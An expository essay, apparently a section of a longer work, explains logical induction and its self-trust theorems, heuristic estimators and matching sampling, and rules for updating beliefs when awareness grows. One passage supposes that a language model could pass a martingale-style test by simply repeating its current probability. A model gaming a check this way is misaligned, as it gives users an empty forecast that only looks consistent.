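Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. For each of several budgets, it scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than that budget. It then adds up all the scaled orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets. This produces a single combined trader that can lose at most $2 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

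The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot make money. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of every ticket the trader wants to buy and lower the price of every ticket it wants to sell. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gains therefore stay below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

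### What an inductor expects of its later prices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". The supporting theorems concern a day n and a later day m = f(n), where f is a suitable rule such as doubling n. X_n is a number between 0 and 1 whose definite value the inductor may not have computed yet, and E_n[X_n] is the inductor's expectation of X_n on day n. The symbol ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

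The theorem on expected future expectations is

E_n[X_n] ≈ E_n[E_m[X_n]].

If X_n is 1 when a sentence φ_n is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes the theorem of no expected net update,

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_m(φ_n)].

This is the martingale property for changes in credence produced by computation. For example, suppose the inductor has a credence of 0.1 on day n that the nth digit of π is a 7, and will have computed the digit by day m. Its credence will then be 1 or 0, with an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so it can be certain that its credence will change while expecting no change on average. Both theorems require that an efficient program can write out the sequence of sentences or numbers.

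If this failed, a trader could profit by betting on the later price. The market sells tickets only on sentences, but a bundle of small tickets can approximate a bet on a number. Suppose ten tickets pay $0.10 each if the later price exceeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Together they pay roughly the later price, and dividing the bundle into more, smaller tickets makes the match closer. Now suppose the inductor prices φ at $0.40 on day n but expects its price on day m to be $0.60. Let q be the actual price of φ on day m.

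| What the trader does | Cash |
|---|---|
| Day n: buys a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true | −$0.40 |
| Day n: sells a bundle that pays the day-m price of φ | +$0.60 |
| Day m: sells the ticket on φ at that day's price | +q |
| Later: pays out on the bundle, once the deductive process has established q | −q |
| Total | +$0.20 |

The trader gains $0.20 without predicting q or knowing whether φ is true. Until the deductive process establishes q, some remaining worlds give the bundle its maximum value of $1, so the trader could appear to have lost as much as $0.80. It can limit this risk by finishing one round before it starts another. If gaps of this size keep recurring, its gains grow without limit and it exploits the market. If the inductor instead expects the price to fall, the trader reverses the trades. The same method enforces the theorem on expected future expectations, with a bundle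 that pays X_n in place of the ticket on φ. An actual trader's orders must be continuous, so they would have to increase gradually with the size of the gap.

The martingale property alone did not rule out the doctor who expected to be misled, whose two errors cancelled. A stronger theorem excludes her. It is

E_n[X_n × w_m] ≈ E_n[E_m[X_n] × w_m],

where w_m is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the prices up to day m. We can choose a weight of 1 when her later credence in infection is 0.8 and 0 when it is 0.2. Her credence was 0.10 that she would end at 0.8 and the patient would be infected, so the left side is 0.10. The right side is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. An inductor cannot go on making errors like this indefinitely over an efficiently computable sequence of questions.

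The self-trust theorem is closest to reflection. Let I_m be a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price P_m(φ_n) rises past a level p_n, and let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if not. Then

E_n[1(φ_n) × I_m] ≳ p_n × E_n[I_m],

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by E_n[I_m] gives roughly

P_n(φ_n given P_m(φ_n) > p_n) ≥ p_n.

The inductor's present credence in φ, conditional on its later being more than 95 per cent confident of φ, should be at least 0.95. This reading is reliable only if E_n[I_m] does not shrink towards zero. If it does, both sides of the theorem's inequality become negligible, and the theorem barely constrains their ratio.

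### A sentence about its own price

A sentence about its own later price shows why the weight has to be continuous. Let φ be the sentence "The price of φ on day m will be below $0.50." If the price turns out to be exactly $0.50, φ is false. An inductor that has worked this out should have a credence close to 0 in φ, conditional on its later credence being exactly 0.5, but strict reflection would require 0.5. The inductor would be right to violate reflection here, even though neither drugs nor forgetfulness will affect its later belief.

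Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor can violate strict reflection in this case and still satisfy the self-trust theorem. Its credence in φ should be very low given that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 given that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5. The gradual weight corresponds to the second condition.

A similar sentence about the current day shows why traders' orders must be continuous. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below $0.50". A trader that could buy χ at any price below $0.50 and sell it otherwise would trade at every price. If its orders must vary continuously with the price, there is a price at which it does not trade. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the inductor's prices approach $0.50 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

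### A guarantee with no deadline

The classical betting argument applies to an agent's credences on a particular day. If the agent violates reflection on Monday, a bettor can build a Dutch strategy from that one violation. But a violation on a single day does not disqualify a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor is still an inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, and the same is true for any finite number of days. A trader with a fixed strategy can make only a finite profit from finitely many bad days, and the logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited profit.

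A classical Dutch book must guarantee a profit, but the criterion also counts a trader as exploiting the market if it loses on some rounds, as long as its losses stay within a limit and its gains do not. For example, the trader in Doob's argument buys low and sells high, and might be left with a worthless ticket. An inductor's prices must still converge, because otherwise such a trader could exploit them.

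We cannot compute how long an inductor's beliefs will take to become reliable. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by running two searches at once. In the first, we would look for a proof. In the second, we would look for a price that was outside some margin after the day the rule gave for it, which would show that the sentence had no proof. The second search would eventually succeed for any sentence without a proof, because the price of such a sentence converges to something below $1. But no program can decide provability for theories as strong as arithmetic, a result known since the 1930s, so the rule cannot exist.

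The limit on the traders is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues chose programs whose running time grows as a power of n because this class has useful mathematical properties, and they note that the method would also work with slower or faster traders. A weaker class of traders would give a weaker standard, so a reasoner is consistent only relative to a class of traders. The classical theory avoids this dependence by requiring the agent to know every logical truth.

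### Trusting a program and trusting a machine

In the self-trust theorem, P_m(φ_n) is the output of a program described in the language of arithmetic. The theorem therefore covers the results of the program's own code, which Demski thought it could trust, and not whatever its computer displays. The diner could trust his later credence only on the condition that he would not forget his meal. For an inductor, the corresponding condition is that every step of the calculation goes right, and this is already part of the definition of P_m(φ_n).

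The self-trust theorem sets hardware aside, which makes it easier to satisfy but less useful to a physical system. Such a system would also need some credence that its hardware will run the program correctly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also sets hardware aside, treating its details as unimportant if it runs the software faithfully. In a follow-up the same year, Demski instead gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

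The theorems also assume that a computable process supplies all of the inductor's input. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of its sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, so it would learn about the world and mathematics together, but they leave this to later work.

### When should one inductor trust another?

The trade in the table depends on both tickets referring to the same market. On day m the trader sells φ for q and owes the same q on the bundle. If the bundle paid the price of φ in a different inductor's market, the trader might sell φ for $0.30 and owe $0.70. The argument for self-trust therefore gives an inductor no reason to expect its credence to match another's.

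The first inductor could still learn to rely on the second inductor's record. If traders could read the second inductor's prices in time, and those prices were consistently more accurate on some recognizable type of question, a trader could profit whenever the first inductor ignored them. This doesn't help if the second inductor's advantage comes from computing so much more that no efficient trader can reproduce its prices. The two may also disagree permanently about sentences that their theory leaves undecided, because the criterion does not fix a single credence for those.

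Demski's recent research centres on this problem. In *Abram Demski*, his project description for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. He asks, as an open question, when the first should trust the second.

*Understanding Trust* defines trust differently, saying that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent might defer to a forecaster's credences and still want to change how the forecaster acts on them, so a theorem about credences would not show that the agent trusts the forecaster in this sense. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses its entire plan of action at once never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, if only its outward behaviour affects the results.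 They find this unsatisfying because a single computation makes every decision, so there is no later agent for the earlier one to trust.

In their other main approach, an agent makes its decisions one at a time. The first proof for such an agent needs an added assumption, which they describe as an unjustifiable belief that the agent's own decisions are good. They want results that follow what they call the Vingean principle, which requires that one agent be able to trust another even if it cannot predict what the other will do. An inductor meets this requirement for its own later prices, since it can trust them before it can compute them. *Seeking Collaborators* reports a limited result of this kind for decision-making based on logical induction.

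### What the criterion can offer for trained networks

The published algorithm is too slow to use in a practical system. It finds each day's prices by listing possible sets of prices and testing them one at a time. Each test checks how the combined trader would fare under every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded, and just 40 sentences have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and give no exact figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They intend logical induction as a theoretical ideal that practical methods might approximate.

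The criterion is uninformative when applied strictly to a trained network. A network with fixed weights and a maximum input length will eventually face sentences too long for it to read, while traders have more computing time each day. Some simple trader would then exploit it, however well it reasons about shorter questions. But no finite record of a reasoner's answers can show that it violates the criterion, because the criterion allows any finite set of mistakes.

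A finite version of the betting game is more useful. An experimenter can give each of several simple trading strategies a budget and let them trade against a model's stated probabilities over many questions. In the earlier example, the model's probability rose from 0.5 to an average of 0.82 after reasoning. A profit from that drift on one question is weak evidence of a flaw. But if the same drift appears across hundreds of unrelated questions, a trader that buys before the reasoning and sells after it gains an average of $0.32 on each. This trader needs no knowledge of the subject and almost no computing power, so the model has missed a pattern that a very simple program can find. The theorems do not establish how many questions are enough, or which strategies a model of a given size should be able to withstand.

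## Should an estimator be able to predict how a new argument will move it?

The guarantees for a logical inductor concern the long run, so they do not determine how far one new calculation should move an estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this smaller question in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They want an algorithm that takes an argument about a quantity and returns a sensible estimate, even if the argument is not a proof.

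Mathematicians often reason this way. About one in a billion whole numbers near e raised to the power of a billion is prime, so a run of 1,000 billion of them should contain about 1,000 primes. We may be unable in practice to prove that the count lies between 500 and 2,000, but we can still be quite confident that it does.

### An estimate that changes with each proof

A heuristic estimator G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). G should presume that two parts of a calculation are independent until an argument shows a connection between them. Like a program that checks proofs, G doesn't search for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimate is limited by the arguments it receives.

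Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, G has no reason to favour any digit from 0 to 9, so it should estimate each of the twenty digits at 4.5 and the sum at 90. It then receives a proof that 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876², which shows that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5. The estimate for that digit rises by 0.5 and the other nineteen stay the same. Further proofs settle the remaining digits one at a time.

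| Square roots with a proof | Sum of the known digits | Digits still unknown | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 19 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| √101 to √110 | 37 | 10 | 82 |
| √101 to √120 | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The first estimate was 12 too high, but it wasn't a bad one, because the sum of twenty random digits typically differs from 90 by about 13. An argument can also be useful without determining a digit exactly. For example, if G learned only that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8, it should estimate that digit at 6.5 and the sum at 92.

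### Errors that G could have foreseen

Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Their simplest formal version of this principle is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The left side is G's estimate, using only the smaller set, of what it would estimate using the larger one. This should equal its present estimate. For example, G estimates 90 before processing the proof about √101, so its best guess of what it will estimate afterwards should also be 90. The later estimate will be 90.5, and G could find this out by processing the proof now, but it would then be using an argument outside the smaller set.

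This is the martingale property with sets of arguments in place of days, and it has the same weakness. Suppose G moves its estimate twice as far as it should when it learns the sixth decimal of √101. A digit of 9 would take it from 90 to 99 instead of 94.5, and a digit of 0 would take it to 81 instead of 85.5. The new estimate still averages 90 over the ten possible digits, so the expected change before G reads the proof is zero, even though the new estimate is too high whenever the digit is 5 or more.

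Error orthogonality catches this mistake. For any two quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both contained in Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Suppose G estimates Y, and also estimates another quantity X using no arguments beyond those it used for Y. If G expects the product of its error on Y and its estimate of X to differ from zero, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X.

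In the overreacting case, let X be the sixth decimal of √101. If that digit is d, the error in the estimate of the sum is 4.5 − d on average, and the average of (4.5 − d) × d over the ten digits is −8.25. G could correct its estimate by subtracting d − 4.5. The property allows errors that can be predicted only with further arguments. Someone who has read the proof about √101 can see that the estimate of 90 is probably half a point too low, but G had not read it.

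### Can G pass by following a special rule?

G could satisfy iterated estimation without reasoning any better. It could recognize questions of the form "What would G estimate if it also had these arguments?" and return its present estimate. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how G handles every question. They leave open whether two other requirements, linearity and respect for proofs, would prevent this trick. Linearity requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs requires, for example, that G never give a negative estimate once an argument has proved that the quantity is at least zero.

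A language model could use the same trick by repeating its current probability when a user asks what probability it will give after an hour's reasoning. This forecast would satisfy the martingale property exactly, but the user would learn nothing from it about how the reasoning tends to change the model's estimate.

Both properties are also awkward to use when designing an estimator. A designer wants to know what G should return for simple expressions, but even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains G's code, which the designer has not written yet. Reasoning about a complicated algorithm's estimates of its own output may also be unwieldy.

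An estimator with unpredictable errors can also be misled by a selective informant. Suppose someone works out all twenty digits and shows G only the proofs for the nine digits that are 5 or more, which add up to 60. If G estimates the other eleven at 4.5 each, its total is 109.5, but the true sum is 78. Anyone who knew how the informant chose the proofs could have predicted the direction of the error. Christiano and colleagues list such cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved problem, and leave open whether G itself should have to notice the selection. The participant who learned "green" faced the same difficulty, because the right response depended on what else she might have heard.

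### Accuracy over many problems

To avoid asking G about itself, Christiano and colleagues consider replacing the outer G with an average over a known distribution of problems. Let f(Y) be the estimate for a problem Y, and let X be a predictor, meaning any number that we can compute from the problem. The estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. If X is always 1, the condition says that the estimates are right on average. If X is f(Y) itself, the estimator is self-accurate, and multiplying all its estimates by a constant would not improve them. In general, X-accuracy means that adding a multiple of X to the estimates cannot reduce their average squared error.

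Suppose each problem is to calculate 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that returns 3b has an error of 2a. Its errors average zero and are unrelated to its estimates, but the average of the error times a is 2, so the estimator is not a-accurate. Adding 2a to the estimate removes the error.

An estimator with several rough methods for the same problem can combine them by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum with the lowest average squared error. This sum is accurate with respect to each method and to itself. But finding the weights requires the average product of each pair of methods' outputs, which measures how much the two methods overlap.

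### A counting problem inside a simple estimate

The first case study concerns the expected product of several normal (bell-curve) variables with mean zero. The covariance of two variables measures how they vary together. Writing C₁₂ for the covariance of the first two variables, the expected product of four is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

The sum has one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 such pairings, so adding the terms one by one soon becomes impractical. An approximate method can add only some of them instead. If the terms have a suitable structure, it can cover an enormous number of them quickly by multiplying a few short sums together.

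In the test distribution, the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of two rough methods' estimates is then the number of pairings they share. Suppose there are four variables, which give three pairing terms, and one method adds the first two terms while another adds the last two. They share one pairing, and regression gives each method a weight of 2/3, so the middle term counts 4/3 times and the others 2/3 times. If two methods shared no pairings, each would have a weight of 1.

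Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this overlap is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns a logical formula into two methods. The pairings in the first correspond to every consistent way of making the formula's variables true or false. The pairings in the second correspond to ways of satisfying each clause, even if a variable is true in one clause and false in another. The shared pairings therefore correspond exactly to the formula's solutions, so counting them counts the solutions.

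The theorem applies to exact estimators that are weighted sums of the two methods. A more complicated combination might avoid the difficulty, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient one does. They also show how to find approximately correct weights by sampling pairings from one method and checking how many belong to the other. This is efficient unless the methods are nearly redundant. If two enormous sets differ by only one pairing, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The researchers believe that a different form of regression would avoid this growth but could lose self-accuracy.

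### When accuracy gives an impossible answer

The second case study shows that even an accurate estimator can be unreasonable. To calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. Calculating it exactly is also #P-hard. Three rough estimates use only the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. For a table with three rows and three columns, they are

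- row estimate = (6/27) × the product of the row totals
- column estimate = (6/27) × the product of the column totals
- total estimate = (6/729) × (the grand total)³.

The test distribution fills the table with independent normal numbers, which may be negative. For this size of table, regression gives weights of about 0.87 to the row and column estimates and −0.30 to the total estimate. For a table with a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the total estimate is about 0.008, so the combined estimate is about −0.002. But the permanent of a table with no negative entries cannot be negative.

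A more natural way to combine the estimates for such tables is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the total estimate. For the table with rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), this gives (4/3 × 4/3) / (16/9) = 1, which happens to be the exact permanent, while regression gives about 1.80. The multiplied estimate is never negative for a table without negative entries. But it is not accurate in the defined sense, and it is undefined when the total estimate is zero.

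Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot adequately replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Their strongest objection is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. An estimator may be accurate for tables of normally distributed numbers but not for tables of zeros and ones, yet G is supposed to give a best guess about one particular table. They still think a good estimator should satisfy some version of the principle, but they have not found a version they consider satisfactory.

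### What an efficient system can fairly be asked to do

These results are a good reason not to treat every predictable error as irrational. A system with two useful methods may be unable to work out how much they overlap. Its combined estimate will then be wrong in a direction that someone with far more computing power could foresee. The results don't prove that an efficient system must have errors that it could predict itself, because the hardness theorem concerns accuracy over a distribution, and a special rule can satisfy iterated estimation with almost no extra computation.

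A fair requirement must therefore specify which predictors should fail to predict the system's errors, and how much error it allows. Logical induction similarly considers only efficient traders and allows any finite set of mistakes. Such a requirement can also be much easier to check than to satisfy. For a given predictor, an observer can take many questions with known answers, multiply each error by the predictor's value and average the results. This may take exponentially many samples for products of normal variables, because rare, enormous values dominate the average, but not for credences and predictors that lie between 0 and 1.

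### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the researchers adopted a more concrete standard, the matching sampling principle (Alignment Research Center, *Competing with sampling*, 2025). Suppose we want to estimate a program's average output over all its possible inputs. The usual method is to run it on N random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. The principle holds that an estimator with a short explanation of the program's structure can do at least as well in roughly the same time. It must do so "mechanistically", without assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. The researchers have no formal definition of "mechanistically".

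*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example from number theory. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). Suppose we score 1,000 of them and get 600 pluses and 400 minuses, which total 200. Sampling divides 200 by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.2. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the scores are independent and average zero divides 200 by 2³⁰ instead, because under that assumption the scored numbers give no information about the rest. Its estimate therefore stays close to zero. If the assumption is false, the researchers expect that some argument could reveal the pattern and correct the estimate.

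The principle tests the estimator on randomly chosen related questions about the same program, because an explanation could otherwise just state the average. It limits the size of the error rather than the error's correlation with every other estimate, so it avoids the problem of combining predictors exactly. But it needs a distribution of questions, so the objection that the choice of distribution is arbitrary still applies.

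In 2025 the researchers reported a method for estimating the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s that is competitive with sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the work to matrices of 0s and 1s, and to the number of solutions of random logical formulas. These results on random problems are consistent with the hardness theorem, which concerns exact answers in the worst case.

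Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of a simple neural network with random weights from its weights alone, without running it on any input. For a fixed number of layers, the method provably beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to match sampling's error, though it often took longer to run because its code was not optimized for the hardware.

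The method relies on the weights being random. It first treats the activity in each layer as normally distributed, then tracks the simplest departures from that distribution. Training can make more complicated departures important. The researchers suspect the estimator will then need advice about which ones to track, updated after every training step, but they have not yet found a way to produce that advice.

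## What if the agent meets a possibility it had no concept of?

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, including those it will take years to settle. But if the doctor's patient has a disease she has never heard of, she has no credence that the patient has it and cannot even formulate the question. When someone considers a proposition for the first time, philosophers and economists call it awareness growth.

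An agent can become aware of a new possibility in two ways. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes someone who thinks tonight's film at the local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If it occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult to follow, she splits possibilities she already had into finer ones, which is refinement. If it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she adds a possibility outside everything she had considered, which is expansion.

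Conditioning doesn't tell a doctor how to respond to a disease she had no concept of, because she has no old credence in it to update. Treating the missing credence as zero makes matters worse, because conditioning never raises a credence from zero, so she could never take the disease seriously. Jeffrey conditioning doesn't help either, since it only shifts credence among possibilities the agent already recognizes.

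An agent cannot plan her response to a possibility she has no concept of, as she could for a laboratory result. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, points out that asking how you would react to a particular new possibility already makes you aware of it. An outsider might still be able to describe how she is disposed to react, but she cannot examine those dispositions herself. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises a related worry about AI systems that commit early to a bargaining strategy. If such a system has never conceived of its counterpart's attitude to fairness, it might commit to a plan it would otherwise have rejected.

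### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule is that when awareness grows, the ratios between the agent's old credences should stay the same. Suppose the doctor thinks a virus or a bacterium is causing a patient's fever. She then reads about a newly described immune disease that could also cause it, and gives that a credence of 0.2.

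| Cause of the fever | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Bacterium | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| New disease | none | 0.20 |

Suppose an agent has credence 0.60 that an illness is caused by a virus and 0.40 that it is caused by a bacterium. She then learns of a new disease, gives it credence 0.2, and multiplies both old credences by 0.8, so a virus is still one and a half times as likely as a bacterium. This is the reverse of conditioning, because if she later rules out the new disease, she will divide by 0.8 and return to 0.60 and 0.40. The rule doesn't determine whether the new disease should get 0.2 or 0.02. It is stricter in a case of refinement, where the old possibilities still have to add up to 1. If she instead learns only that the virus comes in two strains, their credences must add up to exactly 0.60.

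Karni and Vierø derive the rule by requiring that a person's preferences conditional on the old possibilities stay the same after the discovery. If two bets are both called off if the doctor finds the new disease, her choice between them should be the same before and after she reads about it. This is plausible here, since hearing of a third explanation seems to give her no reason to favour one of the first two. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) give a more general version, in which a discovery can also eliminate possibilities the agent used to take seriously.

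### When the new concept favours one side

Suppose your partner tells you she has to work late, and you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Steele and Stefánsson use this case to show that the ratio of your credences in the two original possibilities can reasonably change, because the new possibility explains what you saw without an affair. Special relativity similarly changed physicists' relative confidence in different claims about the speed of light.

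Their film example shows that refinement can have this effect too. The filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so once she considers the level of the language, she expects it to be easy. She also associates easy language with thrillers. Say she began with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. If she now thinks easy language is 80 per cent likely, and that a thriller is 70 per cent likely given easy language and 30 per cent given difficult language, her credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

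A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps. The filmgoer first adds the new distinction and keeps her old ratios, then revises them when she sees the connection with thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson consider the second step a spontaneous change that would be hard to justify. That objection seems hasty, since Einstein's derivation also changed his credences without any new observation. But the defence would limit the rule to the moment before the agent has thought about the new possibility, so the rule would not constrain the opinion she reaches by thinking about it.

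Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases to raise a different difficulty. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give a credence of 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe its tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead. If you give a credence of 0.2 to the new possibility in each case, the natural responses are as follows.

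| Singer | Coin | Before | After, singer | After, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bob | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | Tails with Stonehenge | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the rule applied to every old proposition, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" would have to remain equally probable, so the second tenant would get zero probability. Applying it only to the narrowest possibilities gives the right answer about the singer, but it would lower your credence in heads to 0.4 because of a picture on the tails side. Applying it to the broader pair, heads and tails, gives the right answer about the coin. But the corresponding pair in the flat is landlord and tenant, so your credence that the landlord is singing would stay at 0.5 however many tenants you thought of. The two cases start with the same credences and the same logical relations,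 so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will handle both.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by separating how the agent's set of possibilities changes from how the agent assigns credences to them. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second. In the coin case, for example, it matters whether Stonehenge is a kind of tails or a third outcome alongside heads and the lion.

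Mahtani's own explanation is that you had attitudes to the new possibilities all along. A second tenant would barely surprise you if you hardly knew the flat and it looked like communal housing, but would astonish you if you had visited Bob and his landlord for years and they told you everything. An unspoken credence would explain how surprised you are. Many apparent cases of awareness growth might then be ordinary conditioning on evidence that also brings a neglected possibility to mind. Mahtani doesn't extend this explanation to radically new concepts, which are the hardest cases for conditioning. It is also difficult to apply to a language model, which returns a probability the first time anyone mentions a claim, whether or not anything in the network corresponded to that probability beforehand.

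### Can bets or accuracy supply a rule?

Pettigrew examines what each of the main arguments for conditioning would imply for awareness growth. The arguments all support conditioning on new evidence, but their implications for awareness growth differ.

Greaves and Wallace's argument works only if each possibility settles which credences a plan would produce. "The cause is a virus" does not settle which diseases she will read about tomorrow, so a plan's expected value is undefined and the argument allows any response. If we filled in her missing credences in any way that fits those she has, the best plan would always be to keep her old credences unchanged. Pettigrew objects that this assumes what it is supposed to show, that her old credences are the right standpoint from which to judge.

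Another argument, due to Gallow, uses the agent's old credences to choose her new ones directly, without a plan. It gives no result for expansion, because the old possibilities no longer cover every way things could be. For refinement, it recommends keeping the old credences, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give a credence of 1/3 each to her being liberal, centrist and conservative. You then discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four positions, as you would have done had you known of all four from the start. That raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. One can reply that subdividing liberals doesn't make them more common. Pettigrew answers that the conventional hierarchy of political labels doesn't show how common the positions are.

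On his view, old credences constrain new ones only while the agent continues to see the world through them. A new possibility can make her step back and realize that she set them using an incomplete list of possibilities. The effect is usually local. Learning a new political category, for example, gives her no reason to rethink the number of white rhinos. Schipper (2025) models something similar with an agent who is slightly unsure which prior to use. She revises each candidate by reverse Bayesianism, but the discovery may also change which one she trusts most, so she may appear to an observer not to follow the rule.

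Pettigrew also denies that any norm determines when an agent must stand by her old credences. This is awkward if she moves her credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.6 without learning anything. Her total squared error over the two days will be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while 0.5 on both days would have given 0.50. He replies that by the second day she can no longer choose 0.5 for both, and that if it rains, staying at 0.4 would be worse than moving. He is right about her choice on the second day, but his reply also lets an agent excuse any revision by saying that she no longer stood by her earlier opinion, much as Maher's definition let her excuse any violation of reflection.

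Betting gives the doctor a reason to change her credences when she learns of a new possible disease. With her old credences, she would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the virus is the cause and $0.40 for a similar ticket on the bacterium. She now knows that if she buys both, she will lose the whole dollar if the new disease is the cause and break even otherwise. A chance of loss with no chance of gain is a weaker defect than a sure loss, but she can remove it only by giving the new disease some credence. The argument does not determine how much credence to give it, or which of the old credences to reduce.

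### Reserving credence for "something else"

The doctor could have avoided that position by reserving some credence for a proposition such as "the cause is something I have not thought of", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all. If she had begun with 0.48 for the virus, 0.32 for the bacterium and 0.20 for the catch-all, she could have given the new disease 0.15 when she read about it and left 0.05 for whatever remained. The expansion would then have been a refinement, with no change to the old credences.

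Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth has this form. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a poetry collection must, if she is coherent, also have a credence that it is neither. When she first hears of short stories, she divides "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". She has learned to tell apart possibilities she had lumped together, just as she would if she learned to distinguish prose poems from verse.

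Critics object that nobody can assign a sensible probability to a hypothesis without content. Suppose a doctor's credence is 0.48 in a virus, 0.32 in a bacterium and 0.20 in a catch-all, "something else". A blood test is positive in 50 per cent of viral cases and 25 per cent of bacterial ones. After a positive result, she multiplies 0.48 by 0.5 and 0.32 by 0.25, which gives 0.24 and 0.08. The virus is now three times as likely as the bacterium, whatever she thinks about the catch-all. But her credence in the virus depends on how often something else would produce a positive test. It is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75 if something else never would, and 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46, if it always would.

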